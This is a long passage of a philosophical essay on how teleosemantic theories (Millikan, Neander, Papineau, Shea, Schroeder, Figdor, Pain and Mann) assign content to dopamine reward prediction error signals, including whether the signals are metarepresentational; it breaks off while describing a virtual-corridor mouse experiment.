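Fodor later pressed the objection with properties that always occur together, by logic or by natural law. Every figure with three straight sides has three angles, and, in his example, every creature with a heart has a kidney. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that if two such properties have different causal powers, as hearts and kidneys plainly do, they can play different parts in a history of selection. If they have the same causal powers, then on one common view they are a single property with two names, and a theory of what a signal refers to has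 nothing to distinguish.

This reply leaves a different problem unsolved. Neander's example is a gene that changes the haemoglobin in an antelope's blood. The blood takes up more oxygen, so the antelope can climb to higher ground, where it finds better pasture. It eats better, resists disease, escapes predators and has more young. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects, because each was a step in how the gene spread.

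The dopamine system has the same kind of history. It responded to sweet tastes by changing neural connections, so animals returned to trees with ripe fruit, and the energy they got from the fruit helped them breed. Sweetness and energy are both part of that history, and would be even if they had sometimes occurred separately. Nicholas Agar accepts this result for the frog and includes every causally relevant property in the content, so the frog's signal means "small, dark, moving food". The equivalent for dopamine would be something like "more sweet, energy-rich stuff than estimated". Most teleosemantic theories instead add a rule that picks out one part of the history.

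### Papineau: the end that belongs to one component

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, states the consumer view as a schema. A consumer whose biological purpose is to achieve an end E responds to a representation R with behaviour B. R then represents C, the condition that ensures that B brings about E. His example is the vervet monkey, which has separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys look up when they hear the eagle call. This protects them if there is an eagle, so the call means "eagle". It would still mean "eagle" even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most eagle calls, because a monkey loses little by looking up needlessly but may die if it misses an eagle.

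The burst leads the consumer, the system that uses the signal, to strengthen neural connections. This strengthening has several later effects, and we could treat any of them as the consumer's end. What the signal represents depends on which effect we choose.

| Possible end E | Condition C under which strengthening achieves it |
|---|---|
| The estimate matches what pressing brings | Pressing brought more than the estimate |
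| The monkey gets more juice | Pressing brings more juice than the other actions available |
| More sugar and water reach the blood | Pressing brings more that the monkey can digest than the other actions do |
| The monkey leaves more offspring | Pressing does more for breeding than the other actions do |

A single burst can meet one of these conditions and fail another. When the monkey with the two levers presses left once more, it gets one drop of juice against an estimate of 0.65, and the neurons burst. The burst is correct by the first line of the table, because the press brought more juice than estimated, but wrong by the second, because the right lever would have brought even more.

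In 2003 Papineau held that the content of the frog's signal was indeterminate because the signal belongs equally to a system for catching prey, a larger system for getting prey into the stomach and a still larger one for digesting it. He later changed his mind and adopted Neander's idea that each component has a *specific function*, which is the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce, at the level of analysis where it appears as a single unanalysed part. The heart's specific function is to pump. Getting oxygen round the body is also a function of the heart, but it shares that function with the lungs, and if the lungs fail, the heart hasn't failed to pump. Similarly, if the frog can't digest the fly, the prey-catching system hasn't failed to perform its specific function.

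For dopamine, the restriction favours the first line of the table. Getting more juice also depends on the mechanism that chooses actions, and absorbing sugar depends on the gut. A learning mechanism that has adjusted its estimates to match outcomes has performed its own function even if the monkey then chooses badly or falls ill. The burst therefore means that the outcome exceeded the estimate, which is again the change reading.

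Papineau also allows for consumers whose purpose is to produce further representations. For example, a detector in the visual system represents edges because later mechanisms process its output in a way appropriate to edges when constructing representations of whole objects. The consumer of the burst resembles these later mechanisms because it produces a revised estimate.

His restriction is harder to apply here than to the heart. The most immediate effect of the machinery in the striatum is a stronger connection. If that were the end, the burst would be correct whenever the connection became stronger, whatever had happened in the world. The schema rules this out if strengthening counts as the behaviour B and the end has to lie beyond it. But which effect comes next depends on which parts of the brain one treats as a unit. A scientist who treated learning and choosing as a single component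 could reasonably take "more juice" to be its specific function and so assign the signal a different content.

His argument also bears on how specific the content is. He treats a desire as a consumer with its own end, so a representation guiding a thirsty animal is about water even when drinking won't help it survive. If one signal serves many ends, its content has to be a condition that suits them all. The same kind of dopamine burst adjusts what a monkey learns about juice, apple and warning lights. "More return than estimated" suits all of this learning, unlike "more juice than estimated", which would suit only part of it. This supports the change reading's use of a general currency, but leaves open whether that currency is pleasant taste, nourishment or something else.

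### Neander: what the producer responds to

On Neander's theory, a perceptual state represents the cause that the perceptual system has the function of responding to by producing that state. If a visual system enters a certain state when something red is in view, and selection favoured it partly for doing so, that state represents red. Selection cannot favour a system for a sensitivity it never had, so the content must be something that can cause the system to respond.

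Millikan's and Neander's rules assign different contents to a brain state of the kimu, an animal invented by the philosopher Paul Pietroski. A mutation causes some kimu to enter a pleasant brain state when they see red. They climb a hill each morning to look at the sunrise, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan accepts that her rule gives the state a content like "fewer snorf this way", although a kimu might not recognise a snorf if it met one. On Neander's rule, the state means "red" because red triggers it.

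Her rule concerns sensory and perceptual states, so applying it to dopamine stretches it. The first step is to ask what dopamine neurons are causally sensitive to. In the recordings, they respond to an excess over the old estimate, not to reward as such or to high value, which again favours the change reading. The experimenter's light is also a poor candidate, because the neurons became sensitive to it during training and no such light played a part in the evolution of the dopamine system.

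Neander's rule favours a different version of the change reading from Millikan's. Juice that hasn't arrived yet cannot cause a burst now, but a rise in the brain's estimate of coming reward can. Suppose the experimenter has secretly emptied the juice tank, and a light the monkey has learned to associate with juice comes on. The neurons burst as usual. Under Millikan's rule, the burst is wrong, because nothing good is on its way and strengthening whatever the monkey did before the light won't help. Under Neander's, the burst is correct, because the estimate did rise and the neurons responded to it as they should.

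Shea objects to this feature of Neander's theory. He wants misrepresentation to explain why a toad does badly when it snaps at black specks that aren't flies. If the toad's signal means only "small and dark", the signal was correct and can't explain the failure in that way. Papineau likewise thinks a healthy system can go wrong merely because its surroundings are unhelpful. In Neander's defence, scientists who study perception want to know how an animal detects things, and they usually suppose that it represents visible features before it represents anything hidden behind them. Errors also remain possible, because if an electrode forces a dopamine neuron to fire when no estimate has changed, the burst is wrong on her theory too.

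Her rule is harder to apply to novelty. New stimuli also trigger bursts, and it isn't clear whether selection favoured this. If ancestral animals benefited from exploring new things, and the response to novelty helped them do so, then responding to novelty is one of the system's functions and "something new" is part of the signal's content. If the response is a side effect of how the neurons detect reward, the content doesn't include novelty. Either history would produce the same neurons with the same pattern of firing.

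### Shea: the correlation that explains the task

Shea starts from *task functions* rather than from a single consumer of the signal. A typical signal in the brain goes to many places, some of which send signals back, so he doubts that each signal has one mechanism whose response could fix its content. An outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions, and if it has been stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback, or by its contribution to keeping the individual organism alive. Deliberate design can take the place of stabilisation.

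The inner parts of such a system correlate with many things. According to Shea, a part represents the condition whose correlation with it plays an *unmediated* role in explaining how the system performs its task. A correlation's role is mediated if the explanation needs a second correlation to make sense of the first.

His toy example is a robot that runs along a line to a charger. One register tracks the robot's position, a second holds the charger's position, and a third holds the difference between them and sets the speed of the wheels. The third register's correlation with the distance to the charger directly explains how the robot gets there. The position register might also correlate with brightness, if the room is lighter at one end, but brightness would help explain the robot's behavior only through its correlation with position.

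Shea also gives a practical test, which is to consider how much the system's success would increase if one correlation became more reliable and the rest of the system stayed fixed. The correlation whose improvement would increase success most is a good candidate for the content. In the two-lever example, the monkey's task is to get juice from whichever lever gives the most. If bursts correlated perfectly with the presence of juice, the neurons would burst for every drop, including fully predicted ones, as in the drop-counting method that sent the monkey to the worse lever. The test favours the change reading because the monkey's estimates would become more accurate and its choices better if bursts instead correlated perfectly with outcomes that exceeded the estimate.

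Another consideration is that different vehicles usually have different contents. Shea illustrates this with ALCOVE, a small artificial network that sorts objects into two categories. Its first layer responds to features such as size, its middle layer to individual objects, and its last layer to categories. Shea's practical test can't rule out that the middle layer already represents categories, because confusing two objects of the same category does no harm. But reading the layer as representing individual objects explains more, because the category reading leaves out a step by which the network solves the problem.

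Each step of the computation contributes something if the reward input represents present reward, the value estimate represents expected return, and the error represents the difference between the two. All three correlate to some degree with reward, but if they were all read as noisy signs of reward, the subtraction would make no sense, since it would take one sign of reward away from another to produce a third. Bursts of different sizes should also differ in content, because a large burst changes connections more than a small one does. They differ on the change reading, but not if both represent "reward is present".

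This way of assigning contents resembles a method neuroscientists already use. They fit several possible learning algorithms to a person's choices, then search brain scans for areas whose activity correlates with the quantities each algorithm uses, such as expected reward and prediction error. Shea points out that this amounts to looking for the correlations that, on his theory, constitute content.

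Shea's theory still cannot always decide between whole sets of contents. In another of Shea's cases, a brain circuit judges the colour of a display of dots. One part might represent that most dots are red or that the display is mostly red in overall density, and another part might represent that the reward depends on the number of dots or on the density. Both parts must concern number or both must concern density, but either pair explains the behaviour. Shaping creates the same problem, because rewards and value estimates can change together without changing the errors. The theory can decide between the sets of contents in the shaping case only if the brain has a separate vehicle for reward, because what that vehicle correlates with would then be a factual question.

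His own view of the dopamine signal goes further than the change reading. His 2014 paper, *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that the signal is metarepresentational, meaning that its content is partly about the content of another representation. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* expresses this idea using a single number that stands for the expected reward of an action, and takes the error signal to indicate that this number is inaccurate.

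In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a commentary on Shea's book, Rupert (2021) objects to the role of success in the theory. He thinks that cognitive science explains patterns in behaviour whether or not they count as successes, and he lists addiction among the cases where talk of success seems out of place. In a reply with the same title, Shea agrees that scientists study much more than success. He claims that correct representations explain success and incorrect ones explain failure, and that task functions determine which outcomes count as which. He adds that a success in this sense can be terrible, such as a well-aimed stabbing. Even if one accepts this reply, addiction still raises a difficulty in the case of dopamine.

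### A possible circle between learning and function

Suppose an experimenter connects the left lever to an electrode that makes the dopamine neurons burst. The monkey gets no juice when it presses the lever, but each burst strengthens the neural connections that produce the press, so it presses more and more. It seems obvious that something has gone wrong, but it's hard to say what on a theory that lets learning create functions.

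Shea describes a child who learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile. Making the parent smile becomes a function of the child's clapping, regardless of what clapping did in evolution. People in experiments similarly learn to press keys for money. The money is enough to explain what the key-pressing is for, and why money strengthens behaviour is a separate question. By this standard, setting off the electrode seems to be a function of the monkey's pressing. Pressing reliably sets off the electrode, and the monkey presses because of what happened when it pressed before.

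If the theory uses this function to determine what the burst means, the burst correctly signals that the monkey has got more of what its pressing is for. The same would hold for a drug that acts directly on the dopamine neurons. Whatever regularly sets off the bursts gets strengthened and so becomes a function, which then makes the bursts correct. Equating content with cause led to the same problem, since no signal with a regular cause could be an error.

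The account is circular because the signal helps to create the standard for its own correctness. The standard is therefore not independent of the signal, and the signal will tend to meet it. The definition of the functions isn't circular, since Shea says that learning from feedback doesn't presuppose that the animal represents the feedback, and so he can define the functions without mentioning content.

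Definitions of reward can hide the same problem. *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors*, a review of the neuroscience, defines a reward as anything that can promote positive learning, lead an animal to approach, maximise decision-making or set off positive emotions. If promoting learning is enough, the electrode's effect is a reward, and the burst is correct on the reward reading as well.

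The most obvious solution is to find a function for the dopamine system that its own learning did not create, and natural selection can provide one. The system spread because it led ancestral animals to food, water and mates. A burst caused by an electrode or a drug is then an error, because it contributes to none of these. Learned rewards can derive their status from this older function. Shea mentions rats that had seen a light together with food and then learned to turn the light on, even when no food followed. The light strengthened their behaviour because it had been paired with food, and food did so because of evolution.

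Evolution gives a standard that is independent of learning, but that standard may be vague. A face-recognition system has a fairly specific evolved function, so when an infant learns a new face, the system acquires the specific function of tracking that person. Shea contrasts this with general associative learning, where the evolved function is only to track something useful that goes with a pattern in the input. If the dopamine system resembles that kind of learning, evolution yields a content such as "better than estimated", which leaves mostly open what makes an outcome better. The reference to juice in "more juice than estimated" would have to come from the monkey's own history.

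An organism's survival can also give its behaviour a function, without relying on the burst. Juice helps keep the monkey alive, so getting juice can be a function of its behaviour apart from the juice's effect on its neural connections. This works less well for the student who presses keys for money or course credit because, as Shea notes, those outcomes don't directly explain why the student is still alive.

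An imaginary case separates these sources. Shea describes a monkey that lightning assembles by chance in a swamp, with the brain and habits of an ordinary monkey. It has no evolutionary history. On Shea's view, its states have no content at first, but it acquires functions as it learns from feedback and feeds itself. On standard teleosemantic theories, which require a history of selection, its states would have no content even after a long life. Suppose this monkey's first lever is the one with the electrode. Its bursts can't be wrong by an evolutionary standard, because it has none, and they are right by the standard its learning sets. They could be wrong only by the standard of what keeps the monkey alive, and that standard begins to count against the electrode only once the monkey has found something to eat.

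### Schroeder: what the reward system receives

Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) suggests looking for the source of the signal's content in what reaches the reward system. The book argues that three aspects of desire, namely action, feeling and reward, have a common biological origin. On Schroeder's view, something counts as a reward for a creature if its brain uses a representation of that thing to drive reward learning. To desire juice is to have a brain that uses the representation "I am getting juice" in this way. What counts as a reward can therefore differ between two animals with the same learning mechanism.

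This view gives the error signal a more specific content than an appeal to evolution does. If a representation of juice feeds into the monkey's reward system, the juice is the reward, and the burst can mean that there was more juice than predicted. The view also allows the signal to be wrong without appealing to the benefits of food. The electrode acts on the dopamine neurons directly, so a burst occurs even though nothing has represented a reward as present. On this application of the view, the electrode produces the effect that a reward would have had, although the monkey never got one.

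Schroeder's view requires the representation of juice to have its content already, so one of the other rules has to determine the content of the sensory states that reach the dopamine neurons. Neander's rule suggests that the incoming state means "sweet", which would make a calorie-free sweetener a genuine reward. Millikan's suggests that it means "energy-rich", in which case the sweetener only seems to be a reward. Schroeder's view avoids circularity as long as the incoming states did not get their contents through learning from reward, which is plausible for tastes but less so for money. A review of his book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also advises caution about the neuroscience and finds many of his bolder generalisations questionable.

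Schroeder later developed the view with Nomy Arpaly. On their version, as Pober (2024) describes it in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, an organism desires something if its reward system treats that thing as a reward when it arrives. That places desire in the term r in the formula for δ. Pober proposes instead that an organism desires something if its reward system predicts that the thing will be rewarding, which is closer to V. The two accounts can differ about an animal that has never tasted juice, because its reward system may be ready to treat juice as a reward but not yet predict that it will be one.

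The philosopher de Font Reaulx argues that reward signals inform a system about its *basic value*, a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. On his account, the signals do not constitute that value, so feeding the reward system is not enough to make something a reward in the sense that matters. The term r would then be evidence of basic value, and it could be misleading. A monkey that gets the sweetener might receive a strong reward signal but little basic value. On Schroeder's view, there is nothing further for the signal to be wrong about, provided that the monkey's brain represented the sweetness correctly and sweetness is what feeds its reward system.

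## Whether the signal concerns the world or the system's own estimate

On the change reading, "expected" could refer either to an estimate stored in the monkey's brain or to the average reward the lever actually delivers. If it refers to the estimate, the burst is partly about another representation, so even very simple learning involves representing one's own representations. If it refers to the actual average, the burst is about the monkey's surroundings, as the frog's signal is about the frog's.

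### Shea's argument

In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), Nicholas Shea argues that the burst is about the estimate. His simplified learner gets each reward straight after the action that earned it, so the formula needs no term for future rewards. Ross Pain and Stephen Mann describe this model in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*. The learner keeps an estimate for each action and chooses actions in proportion to their estimates. If the estimates are 1 for the left lever and 2 for the right, it presses the right lever two times out of three. After each press, it corrects that lever's estimate in the usual way, using δ = r − V.

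For a representation M to count as a metarepresentation, Shea's test requires more than that M represent another representation: "A representational property must figure in M's correctness condition or satisfaction condition". The remark that the day was four degrees warmer than forecast meets this requirement, because its truth depends on what the forecast predicted. A complaint that the forecast is in small print doesn't meet it, because the complaint is only about how the forecast is printed.

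Suppose the monkey's estimate for the left lever is 0.65 and a press brings one drop of juice, so δ is +0.35. According to Shea, this signal means that the estimate for pressing left is 0.35 below the reward just received. If the same drop had followed an estimate of 0.9, a signal of +0.35 would have been wrong. The signal's correctness therefore depends on what the estimate represents, so it passes the test. On his view the signal is also an instruction to revise the estimate in proportion, so the instruction concerns a representation too.

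Shea notes that prediction errors occur in humans, other primates, rodents and perhaps even insects. A bee presumably has no concept of an estimate, but its signal could still be about one, because the content Shea has in mind is nonconceptual. The signal only needs the right kind of correctness condition.

### Ways to do without metarepresentation

Learning from rewards doesn't require an error signal. The new estimate, V + α(r − V), equals (1 − α)V + αr. With α = 0.1, a learner that mixes nine parts of the old estimate with one part of the new reward ends up with the same estimates as one that computes errors, but nothing in it represents a mismatch. An animal's ability to learn from juice is therefore no evidence that it metarepresents. The case for metarepresentation requires a separate vehicle for the error, δ, and the dopamine recordings provide evidence of one.

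Dopamine neurons that carry δ seem to compare what their inputs represent. A sceptic could hold that they merely compare two firing rates, but this is hard to reconcile with how the comparison has to work. Suppose the neurons that carry r fire ten impulses for each drop of juice received, and those that carry V fire five for each drop predicted. When one fully predicted drop arrives, the rates are 10 and 5, but δ should be zero. The circuit therefore has to weight its inputs so that one drop received cancels one drop predicted. The numbers of drops, which are the contents of the two states, match even though the firing rates differ.

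Shea also considers how the philosophers Joëlle Proust and Peter Carruthers treat metacognitive feelings, such as the feeling of being unsure. Proust thinks that some animals use these feelings to monitor their own confidence without representing any state of mind. Carruthers explains much of the same behaviour without appealing to any monitoring of the mind. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, point out that one mental process can control or monitor another without being about it. For example, attention changes what we perceive, but nobody thinks it represents perception. A related system scans what we aren't attending to for anything relevant, and it picks out noises or movements in the world rather than our perceptions of them.

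Carruthers and Williams's main example is an experiment in which macaques judge, for instance, which of two lines is longer. A correct answer earns a reward, a wrong one leads to a dull wait, and a third option lets the monkey skip to the next trial. Most macaques skip more often as the judgement gets harder, and many psychologists have concluded that the monkeys are aware of their own uncertainty. Carruthers and Williams think the monkeys only need to judge that answering is risky. They cite capuchin monkeys, which did not use the skip option sensibly when a guess had a 50 per cent chance of success, but began to when there were six items to choose from and a guess succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time.

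They also doubt that metacognition is ancient, because humans are not very good at it and children develop it late. This is weak evidence against Shea because it concerns people's judgements about their own minds, and a dopamine signal could metarepresent without contributing to those judgements. Their point about control is stronger. The burst changes the estimate, but that alone doesn't make it about the estimate. As the macaque example suggests, one could also challenge Shea's conclusion by finding a condition in the world that explains the behaviour equally well. For the macaques, that condition may be that the choice is risky.

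### More than the lever usually pays

If the dopamine signal concerns only the world, the obvious candidate for its content is "pressing this lever produced more juice than it usually does". This refers only to the lever and the juice, just as "four degrees warmer than usual for June" refers only to the weather. If a forecaster always predicts the June average, comparing the temperature with the forecast gives the same number as comparing it with the average. Similarly, once the monkey's estimate equals the average amount of juice the lever produces, an outcome exceeds the estimate by exactly as much as it exceeds the average.

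The two readings give different results while the monkey is still learning. Suppose a lever delivers one drop on every press and the monkey starts with an estimate of zero. Every press gives a positive δ until the estimate reaches 1. None of these presses delivers more than the lever usually does, so on the world-directed reading every burst is false, even though the monkey learns from these bursts how much the lever delivers.

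We can also ask what would happen if the signal tracked the world-directed condition perfectly. Let μ (the Greek letter mu) be the lever's true average payment. The learning rule would become:

V ← V + α(r − μ)

If the update used r − μ, the estimate V would never move for a lever that always gives the same amount, because r − μ would always be zero. For a lever that gives random amounts, r − μ is zero on average, so the estimate would drift without heading towards μ. A monkey with two levers, one giving one drop and the other two, would never learn to prefer the better one. With the actual rule, the average correction is α(μ − V), which raises the estimate when it is too low and lowers it when it is too high. Successful learning therefore depends on comparing the reward with the estimate.

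A defender of the world-directed reading could replace "usually" with a phrase closer to the monkey's experience. The learning rule makes V a weighted average of the lever's past rewards, with recent rewards counting most. So after many presses, δ is the amount by which the latest reward exceeds that average, which is a fact about the lever's history. The phrase "more reward than this lever has recently delivered" also fits the bursts of an untrained monkey, if a lever with no history counts as having delivered nothing.

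This version fails when something other than the lever changes the estimate. Suppose the lever has always delivered one drop, the monkey has learned this, and a disturbance in the brain then raises the estimate to 3. On the next press, δ is 1 − 3 = −2, so the neurons pause. The pause is a mistake on the history reading, because the lever delivered the same amount as always. But with a learning rate of 0.1, the pause lowers the estimate to 2.8, and later pauses bring it back towards 1. If the signal had followed the lever's history, it would have been zero and the estimate would have stayed at 3.

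This case is stronger if such repairs are often needed. Connections between neurons are noisy and memories fade, so correcting disturbed estimates has plausibly always been part of what makes the mechanism useful. If disturbances had been too rare to affect an ancestral animal's chances of surviving and reproducing, a theory based on past selection would give less reason to reject the history reading.

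### An estimate that is already right

Even if the burst is about the estimate, it could mean "the estimate is too low" or only "this outcome exceeded the estimate". Millikan's rule did not decide between them. A lever that pays one drop at random on half of all presses shows how they differ. Its average payment μ is 0.5, and the prediction error has two parts:

r − V = (r − μ) + (μ − V)

The term r − μ is due to chance on a single press, and μ − V is the error in the estimate. The table gives both for three estimates.

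| Estimate | Outcome | δ | Luck (r − μ) | Error in the estimate (μ − V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Juice | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| 0.2 | No juice | −0.2 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| 0.5 | Juice | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | No juice | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Juice | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| 0.8 | No juice | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

"This action brought more reward than it usually does" is a claim about luck, and "the estimate is too low" is a claim about error in the estimate. The signal δ is the difference between the outcome and the estimate. That difference is the sum of the luck and the error, so δ matches neither claim on its own.

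If a press delivers juice half the time, an estimate of 0.5 is exactly right. Every signal is then false if a burst means that the estimate is too low and a pause means that it is too high, but true if they mean that the outcome exceeded the estimate or fell short of it. When the estimate is 0.2, a press without juice produces a pause even though the estimate is too low and should go up.

The learning rule works despite this because it relies on averaging over many trials. With an estimate of 0.2, half the errors are +0.8 and half are −0.2, so the average is +0.3, exactly the amount by which the estimate is too low. With an estimate of 0.5 the average is zero, and with 0.8 it is −0.3. Luck cancels out, leaving the error in the estimate. For this to work, each δ has to match the difference between one outcome and the estimate, but no single δ has to match the error in the estimate.

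The same reading makes sense of the small learning rate, because a single outcome is weak evidence about an average and should change the estimate only slightly. If a burst of +0.5 meant that the estimate was 0.5 too low, the right correction would be to add the full 0.5, and the estimate would jump to 1 after every drop of juice and fall to 0 after every miss. With a learning rate of 0.1, it moves by only about 0.05 each time and stays close to the true average.

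Frequent error doesn't rule out "the estimate is too low" as the signal's content, since a vervet's eagle call can mean "eagle" even if most calls are false alarms. Shea's practical test is to consider which correlation would help most if it became more reliable, and it seems to favour this reading. If δ perfectly tracked the error in the estimate, the monkey could learn the lever's average reward in a single press, with a learning rate of 1. But producing such a signal would require knowing the average, and a system that already knew the average would have nothing to learn. The test is meant to change one correlation while holding the rest of the system fixed, and this change would make the rest of the system unnecessary. The content "this outcome exceeded the estimate" is enough to explain how the actual rule succeeds with the information it has.

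Shea's own wording, that the estimate *differs from* the current feedback, fits this more modest content. A signal with this content still meets his test for metarepresentation, because the estimate's content of 0.5 is part of what makes a signal of +0.5 correct.

### The estimate as a standard of comparison

The more modest content may also be easier to explain away. A clock that shows five o'clock is right or wrong relative to a time zone, but it isn't about time zones. The estimate might likewise set the standard by which the burst measures an outcome, without being part of what the burst is about. When one drop follows an estimate of 0.65, a burst of +0.35 would mean "this press yielded 0.35 drops more than 0.65 drops", which is entirely about juice. On any given press, this is true exactly when "this outcome exceeded the estimate by 0.35" is true, so recordings of firing can't distinguish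 the two.

The way the brain uses the signal gives some reason to prefer Shea's version. A δ of +0.35 occurs when one drop follows an estimate of 0.65 and when three drops follow an estimate of 2.65, and the striatum makes the same correction of 0.035 in both cases. If the estimate is only a standard of comparison, the two bursts have different contents, but that difference does not help explain the correction. If both bursts mean that the outcome exceeded the estimate by 0.35, their shared content explains why the same correction is appropriate for both.

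The estimate also differs from a time zone in that it changes whenever δ isn't zero, while reading a clock doesn't change the time zone. Because the signal is used to correct the estimate, it would be odd to leave the estimate out of the signal's content. This reason would not apply to an error measured against a fixed baseline. These considerations concern which description explains more, and they are weaker than the case against "more than the lever usually pays", a reading that would have stopped the monkey from learning.

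### Figdor's alternative: evaluation instead of representation

In *Shannon + Friston = Content*, Figdor agrees that prediction errors have content, but she says they are evaluations, not representations, and rejects Shea's view for that reason. She is writing about predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and passes on only what it failed to predict. She roughly paraphrases the content of an error signal as "Discrepancy of this size in this direction."

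In one argument, Figdor says that beliefs are supposed to match the world and desires are supposed to bring the world into line with them. An error signal is meant to do neither, because its purpose is to register that two other things failed to match. One could reply that it ought to match the discrepancy, but Figdor resists treating discrepancies as a new kind of object for mental states to be about. She fears that this would make the mind harder to explain scientifically, when such an explanation already has to cover how people can think about things that don't exist, such as unicorns.

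The worry seems exaggerated, because a comparison can be true or false without requiring a further object called a discrepancy. "Anna is three centimetres taller than Ben" is about Anna and Ben, and "This outcome exceeded the estimate by 0.35" can likewise be about an outcome and an estimate.

Figdor also applies a principle from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who based content on information. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. She argues that if error signals were representations, the model that receives them should inherit part of their content, yet the theory gives the model and the signal quite different jobs. But a comparison can help correct a representation without copying anything in it. A shopkeeper who learns that a delivery contained two more boxes than the order form listed can correct the stock list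 without being told how many boxes were delivered or ordered.

Figdor allows that error signals can be wrong. If the actual difference is 0.5 and the signal encodes 0.3, it is an *optimistic misevaluation* because it understates the error. If it encodes 0.8, it is *pessimistic*. A signal that encodes exactly 0.5 is a "Goldilocks" error signal. She thinks that such errors of degree and direction don't fit ordinary truth and falsity. But a thermometer that reads two degrees too high or too low still represents the temperature.

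If content is whatever a correctness condition determines, then matching the actual difference counts as such a condition, and much of the disagreement with Shea is about the word "representation". Her description of the content, "discrepancy of this size in this direction", does support the more modest version of his view, because it leaves open whether the estimate was at fault. It should leave this open, since even an accurate estimate will differ from the outcome when a fair coin decides whether the juice comes.

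### Pain and Mann's extension

Pain and Mann accept Shea's conclusion and extend it to predictive processing, a broader version of the theory that Figdor discusses. On this theory, the brain contains layers of models, and each layer predicts the activity of the one below. When a prediction misses part of that activity, an error signal carries the difference back up to the model that made the prediction, and the model adjusts. Pain and Mann argue that the signal's content is that the prediction was off by a certain amount. This content explains why adjusting succeeds, because the adjustment improves predictions when that amount is accurate.

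Pain and Mann describe a brain of this kind as a multi-tasking version of Shea's learner, one that predicts anything a layer has the job of tracking, such as the colour and shape of a lever, rather than only reward. Shea's argument concerns signals that neuroscientists have recorded, whereas Pain and Mann don't think it is settled that the brain contains such layers. They say that if it does, its error signals have the content they describe.

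One proposed adjustment to Shea's account is that an error signal indicates an inaccurate prediction rather than an inaccurate model. The model that issues the prediction represents many causal relationships at once, and the error signal can't have all of them as its target.

This works better for predictions of sensory input than for value. A prediction about the next moment's input is wrong if the input turns out to be different. But in Shea's model, V represents the reward that an action brings *on average*, so an estimate of 0.5 for the random lever is still accurate when the outcome is one drop of juice. An error signal in predictive processing can therefore mean that the prediction was wrong, while a reward prediction error can only mean that the outcome differed from the estimate.

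Pain and Mann's own example also shows how easy it is to return to treating prediction errors as being about the world. Someone wakes at night, seems to see a sinister figure in the corner, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. Pain and Mann say that, before the light goes on, both the predictions and the prediction errors represent that there is a sinister figure. By their general account, the prediction errors should instead be about how far the predictions missed the sensory input.

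Pain and Mann also answer an objection that applies equally to Shea. The error signal is about an estimate whose accuracy depends on that signal. If the estimate also needed the signal to have any content, the metarepresentation would have to exist before there was anything for it to metarepresent. They reply that how a representation gets its content is separate from how it stays accurate. In their account, a model gets its content because its structure resembles the causal structure of the world. The brain may be born with rough models of this kind, which error signals then improve.

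A similar answer is available for V, but it has to rely on something other than resemblance, because a single number has little structure. In Shea's learner, the estimates also guide choice. Suppose we set the learning rate to zero once the monkey has learned that the left lever delivers one drop and the right lever two. Error signals no longer change anything, but the estimates still lead the monkey to press the right lever more often, and this still succeeds because the estimates match what the levers deliver. On a function-based theory, that role in choice can give the estimates their content independently of the error signal.

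### When the outcome is another estimate

Shea's simplified learner gets its reward immediately, so it can compare its estimate only with that reward, r. But the dopamine signal also responds to learned cues before any juice arrives, and the error then comes entirely from the difference between the old estimate and a new one.

To cover this case, we could take the burst to mean that the reward received plus the new estimate exceeds the old estimate. This makes the burst more metarepresentational, since its correctness now depends on two estimates. Or we could take it to mean that the monkey's real prospects exceed the old estimate, with the new estimate only evidence of those prospects. If the juice tank is secretly empty, the burst is correct on the two-estimate reading, as it was on Neander's rule, but wrong on the prospects reading, as it was on Millikan's.

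The two-estimate reading fits what happens next somewhat better. When no juice comes, the pause in firing lowers the estimate for the light but doesn't change the mechanism that computes errors, as we'd expect if only the estimate were wrong.

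## Experiments on whether dopamine tracks value, change in value or causes

One objection to the value reading was that dopamine neurons return to their usual firing rate while value is still high. In other tasks, however, dopamine and value both climb for several seconds as an animal approaches a reward. If the rise in dopamine represents value, the change reading describes only part of what dopamine does.

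### Dopamine that rises on the way to a reward

Lloyd and Dayan (2015), in *Tamping Ramping*, explain why these ramps seem to conflict with prediction errors. An animal that has made the same trip many times can predict each stage from the one before it, so those stages shouldn't keep producing prediction errors.

Some researchers concluded that the ramps represent value. Their evidence came partly from rats working for sugar pellets. A rat poked its nose into a lit port, waited for a sound, and then chose a port on the left or right. Each of these two ports delivered a pellet with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 per cent, which changed from time to time. Dopamine rose in steps through each trial. In all six rats, it matched the values in a reinforcement learning model better than it matched the model's prediction errors. Dopamine also seemed to affect motivation. When the researchers triggered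 extra dopamine as the first light came on, rats that weren't already engaged in the task typically started after 2.2 seconds instead of 2.6.

A ramp alone doesn't show that dopamine tracks value, because prediction errors can ramp too. Suppose an animal passes four places on its way to a reward, γ is 0.9, and its value estimates at the four places are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The error on the first move is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.08, and the errors on the next two moves are 0.16 and 0.32, so the errors rise along with the estimates. Errors rise like this only if value steepens fast enough near the reward. The estimates in the earlier example, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, also rise, but every error is zero.

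### Moving a mouse through a virtual corridor

To separate value from its rate of change, Kim, Malik and colleagues (2019), in *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales*, abruptly changed a mouse's position in a virtual corridor. The mouse stood on a wheel with its head fixed while screens showed the corridor moving past at constant speed, whether or not the mouse ran. Near the end, it got a drop of water. An optical fibre measured calcium, which rises when neurons fire, in dopamine axons in the lower part of the striatum. After several days of training, the calcium signal ramped up over the last three or four seconds of the trip.

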